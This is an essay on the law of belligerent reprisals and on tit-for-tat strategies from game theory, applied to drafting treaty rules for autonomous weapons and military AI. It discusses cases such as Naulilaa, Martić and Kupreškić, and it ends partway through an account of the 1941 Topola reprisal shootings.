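# Belligerent Reprisals and Tit-for-Tat Norms for Military AI

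## What a reprisal is, and how tit-for-tat works

A belligerent reprisal is a wartime act that would ordinarily break the law of war, done in response to an enemy's violation to make the enemy comply. For example, if an army learns that the enemy is shooting its captured soldiers, it might announce that it will shoot enemy prisoners until the killing stops. Lawyers long accepted reprisals because a wronged army had no court or police to turn to. Treaties and judges have since banned all but a few kinds of reprisal.

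Reprisals and tit-for-tat have a new use because states are now arguing about rules for military artificial intelligence. Some of these rules would cover autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks (diplomats are still negotiating the exact definition). Others would cover AI cyber capabilities, meaning the use of AI models to find software flaws or to plan, carry out or defend against attacks on computer systems. Drafters have to decide what happens when one side breaks a rule, and in particular whether the other side may then do the same. The law of reprisals has dealt with this question for a long time. Game theory offers a simple model in tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

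### Reprisal and its neighbours

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct during an armed conflict, such as whom soldiers may attack and how they must treat prisoners, whoever started it. A separate body of law, centred on the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may resort to force at all. People easily confuse the two, since a country under invasion will feel that the invader has forfeited any claim to restraint. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Retaliatory Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2024) that Russia's invasion of Ukraine broke the Charter, but that IHL still binds both armies equally. A reprisal can therefore answer only a breach of IHL, not the wrong of starting the war.

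Abraham Lincoln's General Order 252 of July 1863 shows a reprisal in its old form. Confederate forces were killing or enslaving captured Black soldiers of the Union army. Lincoln ordered the army to execute one Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war. For every soldier enslaved, one Confederate prisoner was to do hard labour until the enemy released that soldier. Lincoln was answering violations of the law with acts that would otherwise have been crimes, and the hard labour, at least, was to stop once the enemy complied. A 1929 treaty banned all reprisals against prisoners of war.

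Much retaliation in war is not reprisal, because it breaks no rule. Schmitt's earlier article, the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023), gives an example from January 2023, when Russia's defence ministry described a missile strike on Ukrainian troops in Kramatorsk as revenge for a New Year's Day attack on a building that housed Russian soldiers. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets at any time unless they are wounded, captured or otherwise out of the fight, and a motive of revenge does not change that. The attacker must still take the usual precautions and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, but needs no prior violation, warning or special permission. Likewise, if no rule forbids a particular autonomous weapon, a commander who sends it against a tank column in anger has carried out an ordinary attack. Reprisal becomes the issue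 only when a rule forbids the weapon or the law protects the target.

Outside war, the nearest relative of the reprisal is the countermeasure: a peacetime breach of an obligation, without force, meant to make another state end its own breach. A state might suspend a trade agreement, or freeze assets that it has promised to leave alone. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, cites a dispute between the United States and France over an aviation agreement. The arbitrators in that case held in 1978 that France had broken the agreement and that the American response was an acceptable countermeasure. The Commission sets countermeasures against retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response such as expelling diplomats, imposing an embargo that no treaty rules out, or ending voluntary aid. Retorsion needs no excuse, since it breaks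 no obligation. (Usage varies: the Guide to Humanitarian Law, published by Médecins Sans Frontières, gives the expulsion of diplomats as an example of "retaliation". Here retaliation means any hostile response to a hostile act, lawful or not.)

*Does One Illegality Merit Another?*, a study of the law of reprisals, distinguishes self-defence from reprisal by purpose. Self-defence uses force to stop an attack, as in Ukraine's resistance to the invasion of February 2022. A reprisal uses an otherwise illegal act to change how the enemy fights, and the war may continue after the enemy's conduct improves.

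Revenge, unlike a reprisal, does not aim to make the other side stop doing something, and it has no legal standing. In April 2022 a Russian strike killed 58 people at Kramatorsk railway station, which civilians were using to flee. The weapon had "payback for our children" painted on it, but the attack came with no demand that Ukraine stop doing anything. A defendant at a war crimes trial also may not plead *tu quoque*, "you did it too".

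The right of reprisal is now narrow. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibit reprisals against the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, extends this protection to civilians and civilian property generally, for the states that have joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross sees a trend towards outlawing reprisals. However, two American military handbooks, quoted by Schmitt, give an example of a reprisal that the law still allows: using a forbidden weapon against enemy soldiers who are still fighting, in response to the enemy's use of the same weapon. The remaining right therefore mostly concerns weapons and combatants, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would also cover.

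Lawyers also disagree about what reprisals are for. On the orthodox view, a reprisal is lawful only if it is meant to enforce the law. Francesco Romani, in the Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict* (2025), argues that this misdescribes warring parties, who retaliate to punish, to restore equality with an enemy who has gained by cheating, and sometimes to show which rules they think apply. Romani would understand reprisals through reciprocity, the idea that what one side owes depends on what the other side does. Most of the treaties and judgments support the orthodox view, but Romani's description better fits how belligerents talk. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both spoke of "symmetrical responses" in the spring of 2025.

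### Three ways to write the rule

A state can write a limit on a weapon in three ways, which differ in what they allow the victim of a breach to do.

An unconditional ban holds whatever the other side does. Under Additional Protocol I, for example, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians. Weapons treaties often include the words "never under any circumstances" for the same purpose.

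A promise of no first use lapses when the enemy uses the weapon first. The victim may then use it too, and need not show that its purpose is to make the enemy stop. Many states once made their promises about poison gas on these terms.

The remaining design keeps the rule in force but allows retaliation under conditions. The United Kingdom made a reservation of this type when it joined Additional Protocol I in 1998. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claims the right to take measures that the Protocol forbids, solely to make the enemy stop. Unlike a no-first-use promise, the reservation requires a formal warning first, a decision at the highest level of government, and an end to the measures when the violations end.

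Each design has a weakness. The unconditional ban leaves the victim to rely on protest, sanctions and later prosecution. Abraham Sofaer, legal adviser to the US State Department, objected in 1987 that giving up even the option of reprisal removes a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. No first use keeps the deterrent, but it depends on establishing who went first, and a false accusation can free both sides from the promise. Conditional retaliation is meant to keep the threat while limiting its abuse, but the injured state judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. For countermeasures, the International Law Commission holds that a state that misjudges the facts is responsible for its own breach, which imposes some discipline, but only after the event.

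The wars and treaties of the past century provide some evidence about whether a threat to retaliate stops people from breaking rules. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a game economists use, isolates the logic of the question.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version discussed here, both score 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Playing many times against the same opponent changes the problem, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds.

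In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, had the highest total score. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with 600 for constant mutual cooperation and 200 for constant mutual defection. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs and games of unpredictable length, and tit-for-tat won again. He attributed its success to four qualities: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it resumes cooperating as soon as the other player does, and its behaviour is easy to understand.

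Tit-for-tat's reputation is stronger than the evidence for it. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed the scores of the first tournament in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol). Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a game, so it would have come last if the tournament had counted games won. They then split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these contests, while two other programs won 30 and 25 percent. But the eight programs that never defect first won 99.7 percent between them. The advantage of not defecting first therefore held up much better under the new format than the advantage of tit-for-tat's particular way of responding to defection.

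### What one mistake does

Axelrod's programs always carried out the move they had chosen and saw the other player's move correctly, but armies do not always do either. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat, and one of them, A, defects once by accident.

| Move | A plays | B plays | A scores | B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defect (by mistake) | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
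| 3 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 |

B answers the accident by defecting on move 3. A returns to cooperating on that move because B cooperated on move 2, so B's defection looks unprovoked to A, and A answers it on move 4. The two then take turns retaliating indefinitely. Each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3, although both are still following a strategy meant to protect cooperation.

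Only another mistake can break the alternation, and it may make things worse. In each round, one player is due to defect and the other to cooperate. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another error.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance *e* of doing the opposite of what they intended on any move. The pair leaves mutual cooperation at a rate of about 2*e*, since a slip by either player is enough, and begins to alternate defections. It returns from alternation to mutual cooperation at a rate of only *e*, since one particular player has to slip. Over a long game departures and returns must balance, so the pair spends twice as much time alternating as in mutual cooperation and, by the same reasoning, twice as much as in mutual defection. It therefore spends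 a quarter of the time in each of the four outcomes, which are mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the two in which only one player defects. The average score is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

The long-run score of 2.25 per move does not depend on the error rate, which affects only how quickly the players reach it. With one error in a hundred moves, the expected score falls to about 2.6 by the fiftieth move and 2.4 by the hundredth; with one in a thousand, the decline takes ten times as long. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, drew attention to this drastic loss at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Two players who choose their moves by tossing coins also average 2.25, as the random program did in Axelrod's first tournament, where it scored 450 over 200 moves against its own copy.

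The figure of 2.25 points a move is probably too high for war, because it assumes that players cooperate by accident as often as they defect by accident. In war, the accidents that the other side notices are mostly attacks, such as a missile that hits a hospital or a strike on the wrong building. If every error is a defection, two tit-for-tat players end up in permanent mutual defection, scoring 1 point a move each. One game in the first tournament came close to that. A program called Joss copied its opponent, except that it defected about one time in ten when the opponent had just cooperated. It scored 230 against tit-for-tat, which scored 225.

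### Forgiving one defection in three

The repair is to let some defections pass. A "generous" tit-for-tat player always answers cooperation with cooperation but also answers a defection with cooperation a fraction *g* of the time. This fraction has to be large enough to end quarrels and small enough that nobody can profit from it. A player who defects once against a cooperating partner gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), then loses 3 (0 instead of 3) if the partner retaliates on the next move. The average loss is 3(1 − *g*), which is at least 2 as long as *g* is no more than one third. A player who defects on every move gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g*, which stays below 3 until *g* reaches one half. To keep both kinds of defection from being profitable, *g* can therefore be at most one third.

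If each player forgives one defection in three, an accidental defection sets off two more on average before someone lets one pass. With errors on one move in a hundred, two such players average about 2.97 points a move over a long game, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity solves the problem of repeated retaliation without exposing a player to exploitation.

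Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar result in 1992 by simulating a population in which successful strategies spread and players sometimes err. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, recounts that plain tit-for-tat does not win under those conditions. It helps drive out the habitual defectors, and then a more generous version of tit-for-tat replaces it.

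*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity with another remedy for mistakes, contrition. A contrite player who defects by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without answering it, so the retaliation stops after one round. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Against players who had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster and still could not be exploited. A third strategy, which changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, did not prove robust.

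Generosity works as a remedy even when no one knows who was at fault for the first defection. Contrition works only if the side that erred knows it erred, believes the reply was deserved, and accepts it without retaliating, which few wartime cabinets seem likely to do.

### Where the game and war part company

Unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, states do not all have the same moves and payoffs. The International Law Commission warned that countermeasures, like other forms of self-help, are open to abuse, and that inequality between states makes the abuse worse. A strong state can punish a weak one for a breach and ignore the weak one's reply. The weaker state may not even own the weapon it would need to respond in kind, which means with the same weapon or type of act. The Commission also worried that requiring responses in kind would reward a state for outrages that its victim was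 too principled to copy.

The game is also played in rounds, in which both players choose at the same moment and learn the result before choosing again. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) discusses non-simultaneous play as one extension of the original model, and the moves in a war are certainly not simultaneous. An air campaign lasts for weeks, and one side may be responding to last month's strike while the other is already responding to that response. Each side can then sincerely believe that it is the one retaliating.

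A program can always tell defection from cooperation, but people under bombardment often cannot tell whether an attack that kills civilians is a crime, an honest mistake, or a lawful strike on a military target nearby. In cyber operations, they may not know who attacked them. Romani's point about disputed rules adds to the problem, because two armies that read the same rule differently will each see the other as the first to defect. The error rate *e* in real conflicts therefore covers much more than accidental defections, and is presumably far above one in a hundred, though nobody has measured it.

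In the tit-for-tat model, only the two players gain or lose, but reprisals also harm people who did nothing to provoke them. Lincoln's order would have put Confederate prisoners to death for violations they had not committed. In 1930, an arbitral tribunal considered the case of the *Cysne*, a ship from neutral Portugal that Germany had destroyed as a reprisal against Britain. In a passage that the United Nations' *Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* reproduces, the tribunal held that reprisals are permissible only against the state that provoked them, but admitted that even a lawful reprisal may hurt the nationals of an innocent state. Forgiveness can also harm people who did not choose it. A generous player that lets a defection pass gives up its own points, but if a government left an attack unanswered and the enemy took this for weakness, its soldiers and civilians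 would suffer rather than the ministers who made the decision.

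## The conditions for a lawful reprisal: Naulilaa, Kupreškić and Martić

No single treaty sets out when a state may take a belligerent reprisal. The conditions come from customary law, which lawyers piece together from military manuals, arbitral awards and war crimes judgments. The best-known early text is the Lieber Code, which the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army in 1863. In Article 27, Lieber accepted retaliation as "the sternest feature of war", because a reckless enemy may leave an army no other protection against repeated outrages. Article 28 allowed it only after "careful inquiry into the real occurrence", and never "as a measure of mere revenge". He warned that unjust retaliation takes both sides away from regular war and "nearer to the internecine wars of savages".

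Under Rule 145 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law, "Where not prohibited by international law, belligerent reprisals are subject to stringent conditions." Stuart Casey-Maslen draws several of these conditions from the study in *Reprisals with Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2025). The enemy must already have committed serious violations, and the reprisal must aim to make it comply. The state must also announce the reprisal as such, use it only as a last resort and keep it proportionate. Other authorities add that the decision must be made at the highest level and that the measures must end when the enemy complies.

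### Naulilaa: a reprisal for a misunderstanding

In October 1914 a small German party from South West Africa, now Namibia, crossed into the Portuguese colony of Angola to discuss food supplies. The two sides used an interpreter and misunderstood each other. At the post of Naulila a Portuguese officer took hold of the bridle of a German official's horse, a German officer drew a pistol, and the Portuguese opened fire, killing the official and two officers. In response, German troops attacked Portuguese posts along the frontier six times between October and December.

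Portugal took the case to an arbitral tribunal established under the Treaty of Versailles, and in 1928 the arbitrators rejected Germany's plea of reprisal on three grounds. First, Germany had no sufficient occasion for reprisal, since the deaths resulted from a misunderstanding and Portugal had not broken international law. Second, the Germans made no demand before attacking. Third, the six attacks were plainly out of proportion to the incident, even if, as the arbitrators were willing to assume, a reprisal need not roughly match the offence. In the terms of Axelrod's game, the shooting at Naulila was a mistaken defection, and Germany retaliated without finding out whether it was a mistake.

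The Naulilaa award is a strange foundation for the law of belligerent reprisals, because Germany and Portugal were not at war in 1914. Portugal remained neutral until 1916. The United Nations Charter has since ruled out reprisals by force in peacetime, and Schmitt reports universal agreement that a neutral state may neither take a belligerent reprisal nor be the target of one. Germany's attacks would therefore be unlawful today even if they were proportionate. But the arbitrators' reasoning did not depend on the two countries being at peace. Andrew Mitchell's *Does One Illegality Merit Another?* treats the limits they set as customary law that later treaties have left in place, even while narrowing the permissible targets.

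The Naulilaa arbitrators defined reprisals as self-help after "an unsatisfied demand", and allowed them to seek either reparation for the offence or a return to legality. The modern law of war allows only the second aim, so a state that keeps breaking the rules to extract compensation after the enemy has stopped is no longer taking a reprisal.

### A prior breach, and the aim of ending it

Whether a breach has occurred is often the hardest thing to establish. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* allows reprisals only after "a careful inquiry into the facts", repeating Lieber's requirement almost word for word.

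The ICRC's commentary on Rule 145 states the orthodox view that a reprisal may aim only to make the enemy comply with the law. Schmitt infers that an act with little prospect of changing the enemy's conduct is not a lawful reprisal, however grave the provocation, and that a response to a single violation that is over is not one either, unless the injured state reasonably believes the violation is part of a series.

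A state also may not take a reprisal in anticipation of a breach. The only permitted purpose of a reprisal is to make the enemy stop violating the law, and an enemy that has not yet broken the rule has nothing to stop doing. Suppose a treaty banned some class of autonomous weapon, and one side used it because its intelligence officers or forecasting software predicted that the other side was about to. That side would be the first violator, even if the prediction was right. It could instead have lawfully warned the enemy how it would respond to a breach.

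The most direct opposition to Romani's theory of reciprocity, described earlier, also concerns the purpose requirement. Veronika Bílková, an international lawyer at Charles University in Prague, replies to Romani in the Lieber Institute's *Enforcement, Reciprocity, and the Elusive NIAC Dimension* (a NIAC is a non-international armed conflict, or civil war). She accepts much of Romani's diagnosis. The orthodox view assumes that rules are clear, that everyone can recognise a violation and that reprisals are a rational way to stop it, but real wars are far less orderly. She objects, however, that if reprisals are a way for armies to negotiate the rules as they fight, the protection of victims depends on what the belligerents will accept during combat. For drafting a treaty, her objection seems the stronger argument, because a court can test whether a state gave its enemy a chance to comply,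 but it is much less clear how it would test whether an unlawful act had restored parity.

### Last resort and warning: the rockets on Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations created to try crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, applied such a test in the case of Milan Martić. Martić, a former police inspector, became president of the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, in early 1994, according to the ICTY's *Summary of Judgement for Milan Martić* (2007).

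On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army attacked the Serb-held part of Western Slavonia. On 2 and 3 May Martić's forces fired rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital, killing seven people and wounding more than 200, according to the ICTY. Martić said in a radio interview on 5 May that he had given the order. *Serb Rebel Leader in Croatia Gets 35 Years*, a news report from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, quotes him as saying he acted "as retaliation" against the Croatian president, Franjo Tuđman, for ordering "aggression against Western Slavonija". By that account Martić was responding to an offensive, and launching an offensive does not in itself break IHL.

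The defence lawyers' better argument was that the attack was a lawful reprisal for violations they alleged Croatian forces had committed against Serbs. They also pointed to military targets in the city, including the defence ministry and the airport.

The trial judges rejected the plea of reprisal in 2007. They found that the shelling was not a last resort, since peace negotiations were still under way, and that nobody had formally warned Croatia that reprisals would follow if its alleged violations continued. The Appeals Chamber upheld both findings in October 2008, according to *Reprisal*, published by the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work. Schmitt reads the trial judgment as based on disproportion instead, but the grounds upheld on appeal were last resort and warning. The trial judges had also considered the rockets, which scattered cluster munitions, indiscriminate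 by nature. The Appeals Chamber accepted that such munitions might be lawful but found that Martić's forces had used them indiscriminately.

The law is less settled on how formal the warning must be. The US manual lists "protests and demands, retorsion, or reasonable notice" of the threat as steps before a reprisal, and Schmitt infers from the "or" that the point is to make sure the offender knows what it faces, by whatever means. Mitchell goes further and would excuse a state from trying other methods at all when it must act quickly to protect civilians or troops from further violations, or when the enemy clearly will not respond to anything else.

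The urgency exception to the warning requirement is understandable but dangerous. Martić could have pleaded urgency without sounding absurd, since a Croatian offensive was in progress. Weapons that select and strike targets within seconds would make the plea available in almost every case, and the warning requirement would then do little to limit reprisals.

### Proportion, and why the response need not match

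Scholars agree that a reprisal must be proportionate but disagree about what it must be proportionate to. The traditional measure is the original violation. Myres McDougal and Florentino Feliciano proposed instead that a reprisal should be sufficient to make the enemy comply, and no more than that. On their view, a reprisal could be more violent than the original violation if a milder one would not work.

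Mitchell rejects that result because it invites escalation, and would apply both limits, so that a reprisal may do no more harm than the violation did and no more than is needed to induce compliance. If an enemy would comply after one proportionate reprisal, a second is unlawful even if the two together would do less harm than the original violation. If only a greater wrong would induce the enemy to comply, the injured state has no effective lawful reprisal. Mitchell's rule therefore differs from tit-for-tat, which always answers in equal measure, by requiring a smaller response whenever one would be enough.

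A proportionate reprisal need not involve the same rule, weapon or type of act as the original violation because, as Schmitt explains, the comparison is between harms. Under the US manual's loose wording, a reprisal should not be "unreasonable or excessive compared to the adversary's violation." The US Army's 1956 manual, in a passage the Yugoslav tribunal quoted, gives the example that using a weapon the law of war normally forbids "would constitute a lawful reprisal for intentional mistreatment of prisoners of war". In a similar example from Casey-Maslen, a state whose prisoners the enemy tortures may never torture in return, but it might use expanding bullets or a blinding laser against enemy soldiers in combat.

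When a reprisal differs in kind from the violation it answers, comparing the two is guesswork. There is no common measure for the torture of prisoners and the blinding of soldiers, and a state that wants to justify itself will choose a comparison that favours it. A response in kind avoids this problem and is therefore easier to defend, although the law does not require it.

Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could easily overlook that reprisals need not be in kind. One side might use a banned autonomous weapon in reprisal for, say, the mistreatment of prisoners, even if its enemy had never used one. Whether the law would allow this depends on the wording of the ban. Casey-Maslen points out that the protocol on blinding lasers does not expressly forbid their use in reprisal. An unconditional ban also rules out reprisals, at least for states that have joined it, whereas a ban that merely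 declared a weapon prohibited would leave room for argument.

### Who decides, who must know, and when it ends

Local commanders may not order reprisals. In its Kupreškić judgment, the ICTY (2000) held that the decision must come from "the highest political or military level". The required level has tended to rise. A manual that international lawyers adopted at Oxford in 1880 left the decision to the commander in chief. In the present US manual, authority "is generally held at the national level", and units may not act on their own initiative. Under the British manual, even commanders-in-chief lack this power and must send a request to the Ministry of Defence for "clearance at Cabinet level".

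Requiring a decision at the highest political or military level keeps angry units from avenging their own dead and forces someone with a view of the whole war to consider what the enemy will do next. This requirement is hard to reconcile with automation. If a government programmed a system to carry out an otherwise forbidden strike whenever its sensors detected an enemy breach, any decision ministers claimed to have made by installing it would have come before there was a breach to investigate, a warning for the enemy to disregard or any harm to measure the response against.

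Martić met the requirement of authority because he gave the order himself as president, but the publicity came too late. The injured state must announce a reprisal as a reprisal, and Casey-Maslen stresses that it cannot attach the label afterwards to excuse a war crime. The American manual also requires publicity, because an enemy that does not know why it is suffering cannot work out what to change. The tribunal's list of conditions in *Kupreškić* does not include publicity separately, but it does include prior warning, and a reprisal meant to secure compliance would make little sense if the offender were not told about it. On either basis, a covert act of sabotage that its author denies could hardly qualify.

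The measures must also stop as soon as the enemy's violation stops, a requirement the tribunal treated as part of proportionality. It added a final limit, "elementary considerations of humanity", without specifying what this would forbid beyond the other conditions.

### Kupreškić: why "you did it too" failed

On 16 April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked Ahmići, a village in central Bosnia, and killed more than a hundred of its Muslim inhabitants. The trial judges convicted five of the six accused in January 2000 and acquitted the sixth. The sentences ran from six to 25 years, according to the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), the tribunal's summary. (An appeal in 2001 cleared three of the five because the evidence against them was too weak; it did not turn on the law of reprisals.)

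Defence lawyers suggested that the attack was somehow justifiable because Muslim forces were doing the same to Croat villages. The judges identified two arguments in this, a plain *tu quoque* and an appeal to the doctrine of reprisals.

The judges rejected the *tu quoque* plea, as the courts that tried war criminals after the Second World War had uniformly done. They held that the plea wrongly treats humanitarian rules like the terms of a commercial treaty, where each state performs because the other does. Most of IHL, they said, imposes obligations that do not depend on reciprocity, because it protects human beings rather than the interests of states. They cited the undertaking in the Geneva Conventions to respect the rules "in all circumstances", and the general law of treaties, which normally lets a party suspend an agreement after another's serious breach but makes an exception for humanitarian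 provisions protecting people. They compared the development of these unconditional obligations to Kant's categorical imperative, under which one ought to fulfil an obligation whether or not others do.

Their ruling on reprisals was bolder. Several important military powers had not joined Additional Protocol I, which protects civilians generally from reprisals. The judges held that these states were bound anyway, because custom now forbade reprisals against any civilians. They admitted that no consistent body of state practice supported such a rule. They relied instead on the Martens Clause, a formula dating from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and "the public conscience" where treaties are silent. Because of the clause, they reasoned, a widespread conviction among states could create a rule even where practice was scant. As evidence of that conviction,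 they cited a 1970 UN General Assembly resolution, the many ratifications of the Protocol, and military manuals that already confined reprisals to the use of forbidden weapons against enemy troops. They also argued that in half a century almost no state apart from Iraq had claimed the right to attack civilians in reprisal.

Britain's manual calls the tribunal's reasoning "unconvincing" and says that the supposed rule "flies in the face of most of the state practice that exists". An American naval handbook still describes enemy civilians as possible objects of reprisal, except those in categories that the 1949 Conventions protect. The ICRC found it difficult to conclude that such a rule had yet formed, though it would presumably have welcomed one. The judges did not need the rule to decide the case. As they noted, Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified the Protocol by 1993, so the treaty ban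 applied regardless of customary law.

*Martić* raises a further doubt about whether reprisals against civilians are always unlawful. If they were, the judges could have dismissed the plea without asking whether the attack was a last resort and whether a warning had been given. Casey-Maslen takes their asking as a sign that the tribunal was at least willing to consider that such reprisals could be lawful.

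The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein proposes a middle course, which Schmitt endorses. In his view, people keep their rights when their government breaks the law, so reprisals against civilians are prohibited, but this argument does not extend to every civilian building or object. For states outside the Protocol, this seems the most defensible reading of customary law. It would leave the most room for reprisals that damage property or computer systems without hurting anyone, if that can be done reliably.

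### Allies and civil wars

Modern wars often involve coalitions, but the law on reprisals by and against coalition members is unclear. Dinstein would allow any member of an alliance to take a reprisal for a breach against another member. Schmitt agrees, partly because the victim may lack the aircraft or artillery to act for itself. Victims would often lack advanced autonomous weapons too.

Dinstein and Mitchell accept reprisals against an ally of the offender that has done nothing wrong itself. This view has some historical support, since the arbitrators in the *Cysne* case protected Portugal as a neutral, and states in the Second World War did take reprisals against their enemies' allies. The ICRC considers such reprisals no longer valid, because countermeasures may target only the responsible state and many military manuals define reprisals the same way. Schmitt finds the ICRC's case "somewhat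 weak" in strict law, because most states have never taken a position, but expects the ICRC's view to prevail. The ICRC's rule is also better if reprisals are meant to change conduct, because an ally that did not commit the breach may have no power to stop it.

Bílková (2014), in *Belligerent Reprisals in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, identifies three approaches to whether reprisals exist at all in civil wars. Under the "extralegal" approach, reprisals are a tool between states and have no place in civil wars. The "permissive" approach allows them without legal limits, and the "restrictive" approach allows them within limits drawn from treaties and custom. Bílková found that treaties and custom do not settle the question and chose the extralegal approach on broader grounds, but noted signs of a shift towards the restrictive one.

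Under the ICRC's Rule 148, parties to civil wars "do not have the right to resort to belligerent reprisals". The rule, whose text appears in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, also prohibits other countermeasures against people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. The ICRC argues that all the practice defining reprisals and their conditions comes from relations between states in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Schmitt adds that because a reprisal is an exception to otherwise binding rules, those who claim the exception must show that states created it for civil wars, which they cannot do.

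Bílková reads the Yugoslav tribunal's judgments in Kupreškić and Martić as allowing reprisals in civil wars in principle, though never against civilians. Romani would also allow reprisals in civil wars, where they could help put armed groups and governments on an equal footing. Bílková answers that the two sides already have a kind of equality, since neither may take reprisals. She adds that armed groups lack the institutions through which anyone could review their claims.

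If Rule 148 is right, a government fighting an armed group that adopts a forbidden autonomous weapon, perhaps one improvised from commercial drones, cannot lawfully respond with the same weapon. It can still attack the group by any lawful means and prosecute its members.

### Whether trials can take the place of reprisals

The judges in *Kupreškić* offered another, empirical reason for giving up reprisals against civilians. They wrote that reprisals once had "a modicum of justification" as practically the only effective means of stopping unlawful warfare, but that the prosecution of war crimes was now more widely available and "beginning to prove fairly efficacious". They added that trials deter only "to a limited extent".

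But such trials remain rare. The Security Council created the Yugoslav tribunal for one group of wars, and most wars have had nothing like it. The tribunal's record on the two attacks described here is mixed at best. It was established in May 1993, a month after Ahmići, so it cannot have deterred that massacre. It had existed for two years by the time of the Zagreb rockets, and Martić ordered the attack anyway and then claimed responsibility on the radio. The judgments came almost seven years after Ahmići and twelve years after Zagreb. A reprisal is supposed to end a violation that is still going on, which a trial held years later cannot do.

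American officials had made a related complaint before the tribunal existed, and the judges quoted it in their footnotes. The head of the US delegation to the conference that drafted the Protocol wrote in 1978 that its ban on reprisals offered no "workable substitute", and that no nation could be expected to absorb massive, continuing attacks on its civilians without responding in kind. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly held that, without reliable neutral supervision, the threat of retaliation remained an important deterrent. Twenty years later, the tribunal proposed trials as the substitute, but the speed and frequency of trials suggest that it overstated their value.

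Reprisals are not necessarily more effective. The US Defense Department, which defends the right to take them, warns in its manual that they can "only strengthen enemy morale and will to resist" and set off a "vicious cycle of counter-reprisals."

The tribunal's better argument was that reprisals harm people other than the culprits, who are usually unknown or out of reach. That objection would hold even if war crimes were never prosecuted, and it is persuasive for reprisals against civilians. It is weaker against the reprisals that the law still allows, in which a state uses a forbidden weapon on soldiers it could lawfully have killed by other means.

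## Hostages and prisoners in the Second World War

The limits on reprisals were well known before the Second World War, and the 1929 treaty had banned reprisals against prisoners of war. German commanders in occupied Europe nonetheless described mass shootings of civilians as reprisals. Lord Wright chaired the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the Allied body that collected evidence of war crimes. He wrote in its *Foreword to Volume VIII* (1949) that the victims of such killings in the two world wars must run into tens or hundreds of thousands. After 1945 several courts had to decide whether any of the killings had met the conditions for lawful reprisals.

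### A hundred for one at Topola

On 2 October 1941 partisans ambushed a German signals unit near Topola in Serbia and killed 21 soldiers (22 in some German reports). Two days later the commanding general, Franz Böhme, ordered the shooting of 100 prisoners for each dead soldier. The Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 7* reproduces the order, in which Böhme asked officials to pick 2,100 inmates from the concentration camps at Šabac and Belgrade, "primarily Jews and Communists". Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the armed forces high command, had set the ratio in September, when he demanded 100 lives for each German killed and 50 for each one wounded.

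Army firing squads shot 180 men on 9 October and 269 two days later. The shootings affected the soldiers so much that the army passed the task to another unit. A security police report of 21 October put the dead at 2,200. The report praised Böhme's order for setting "a completely clear-cut line for action", and counted another 1,755 people shot so far in reprisal for German losses at Kraljevo.

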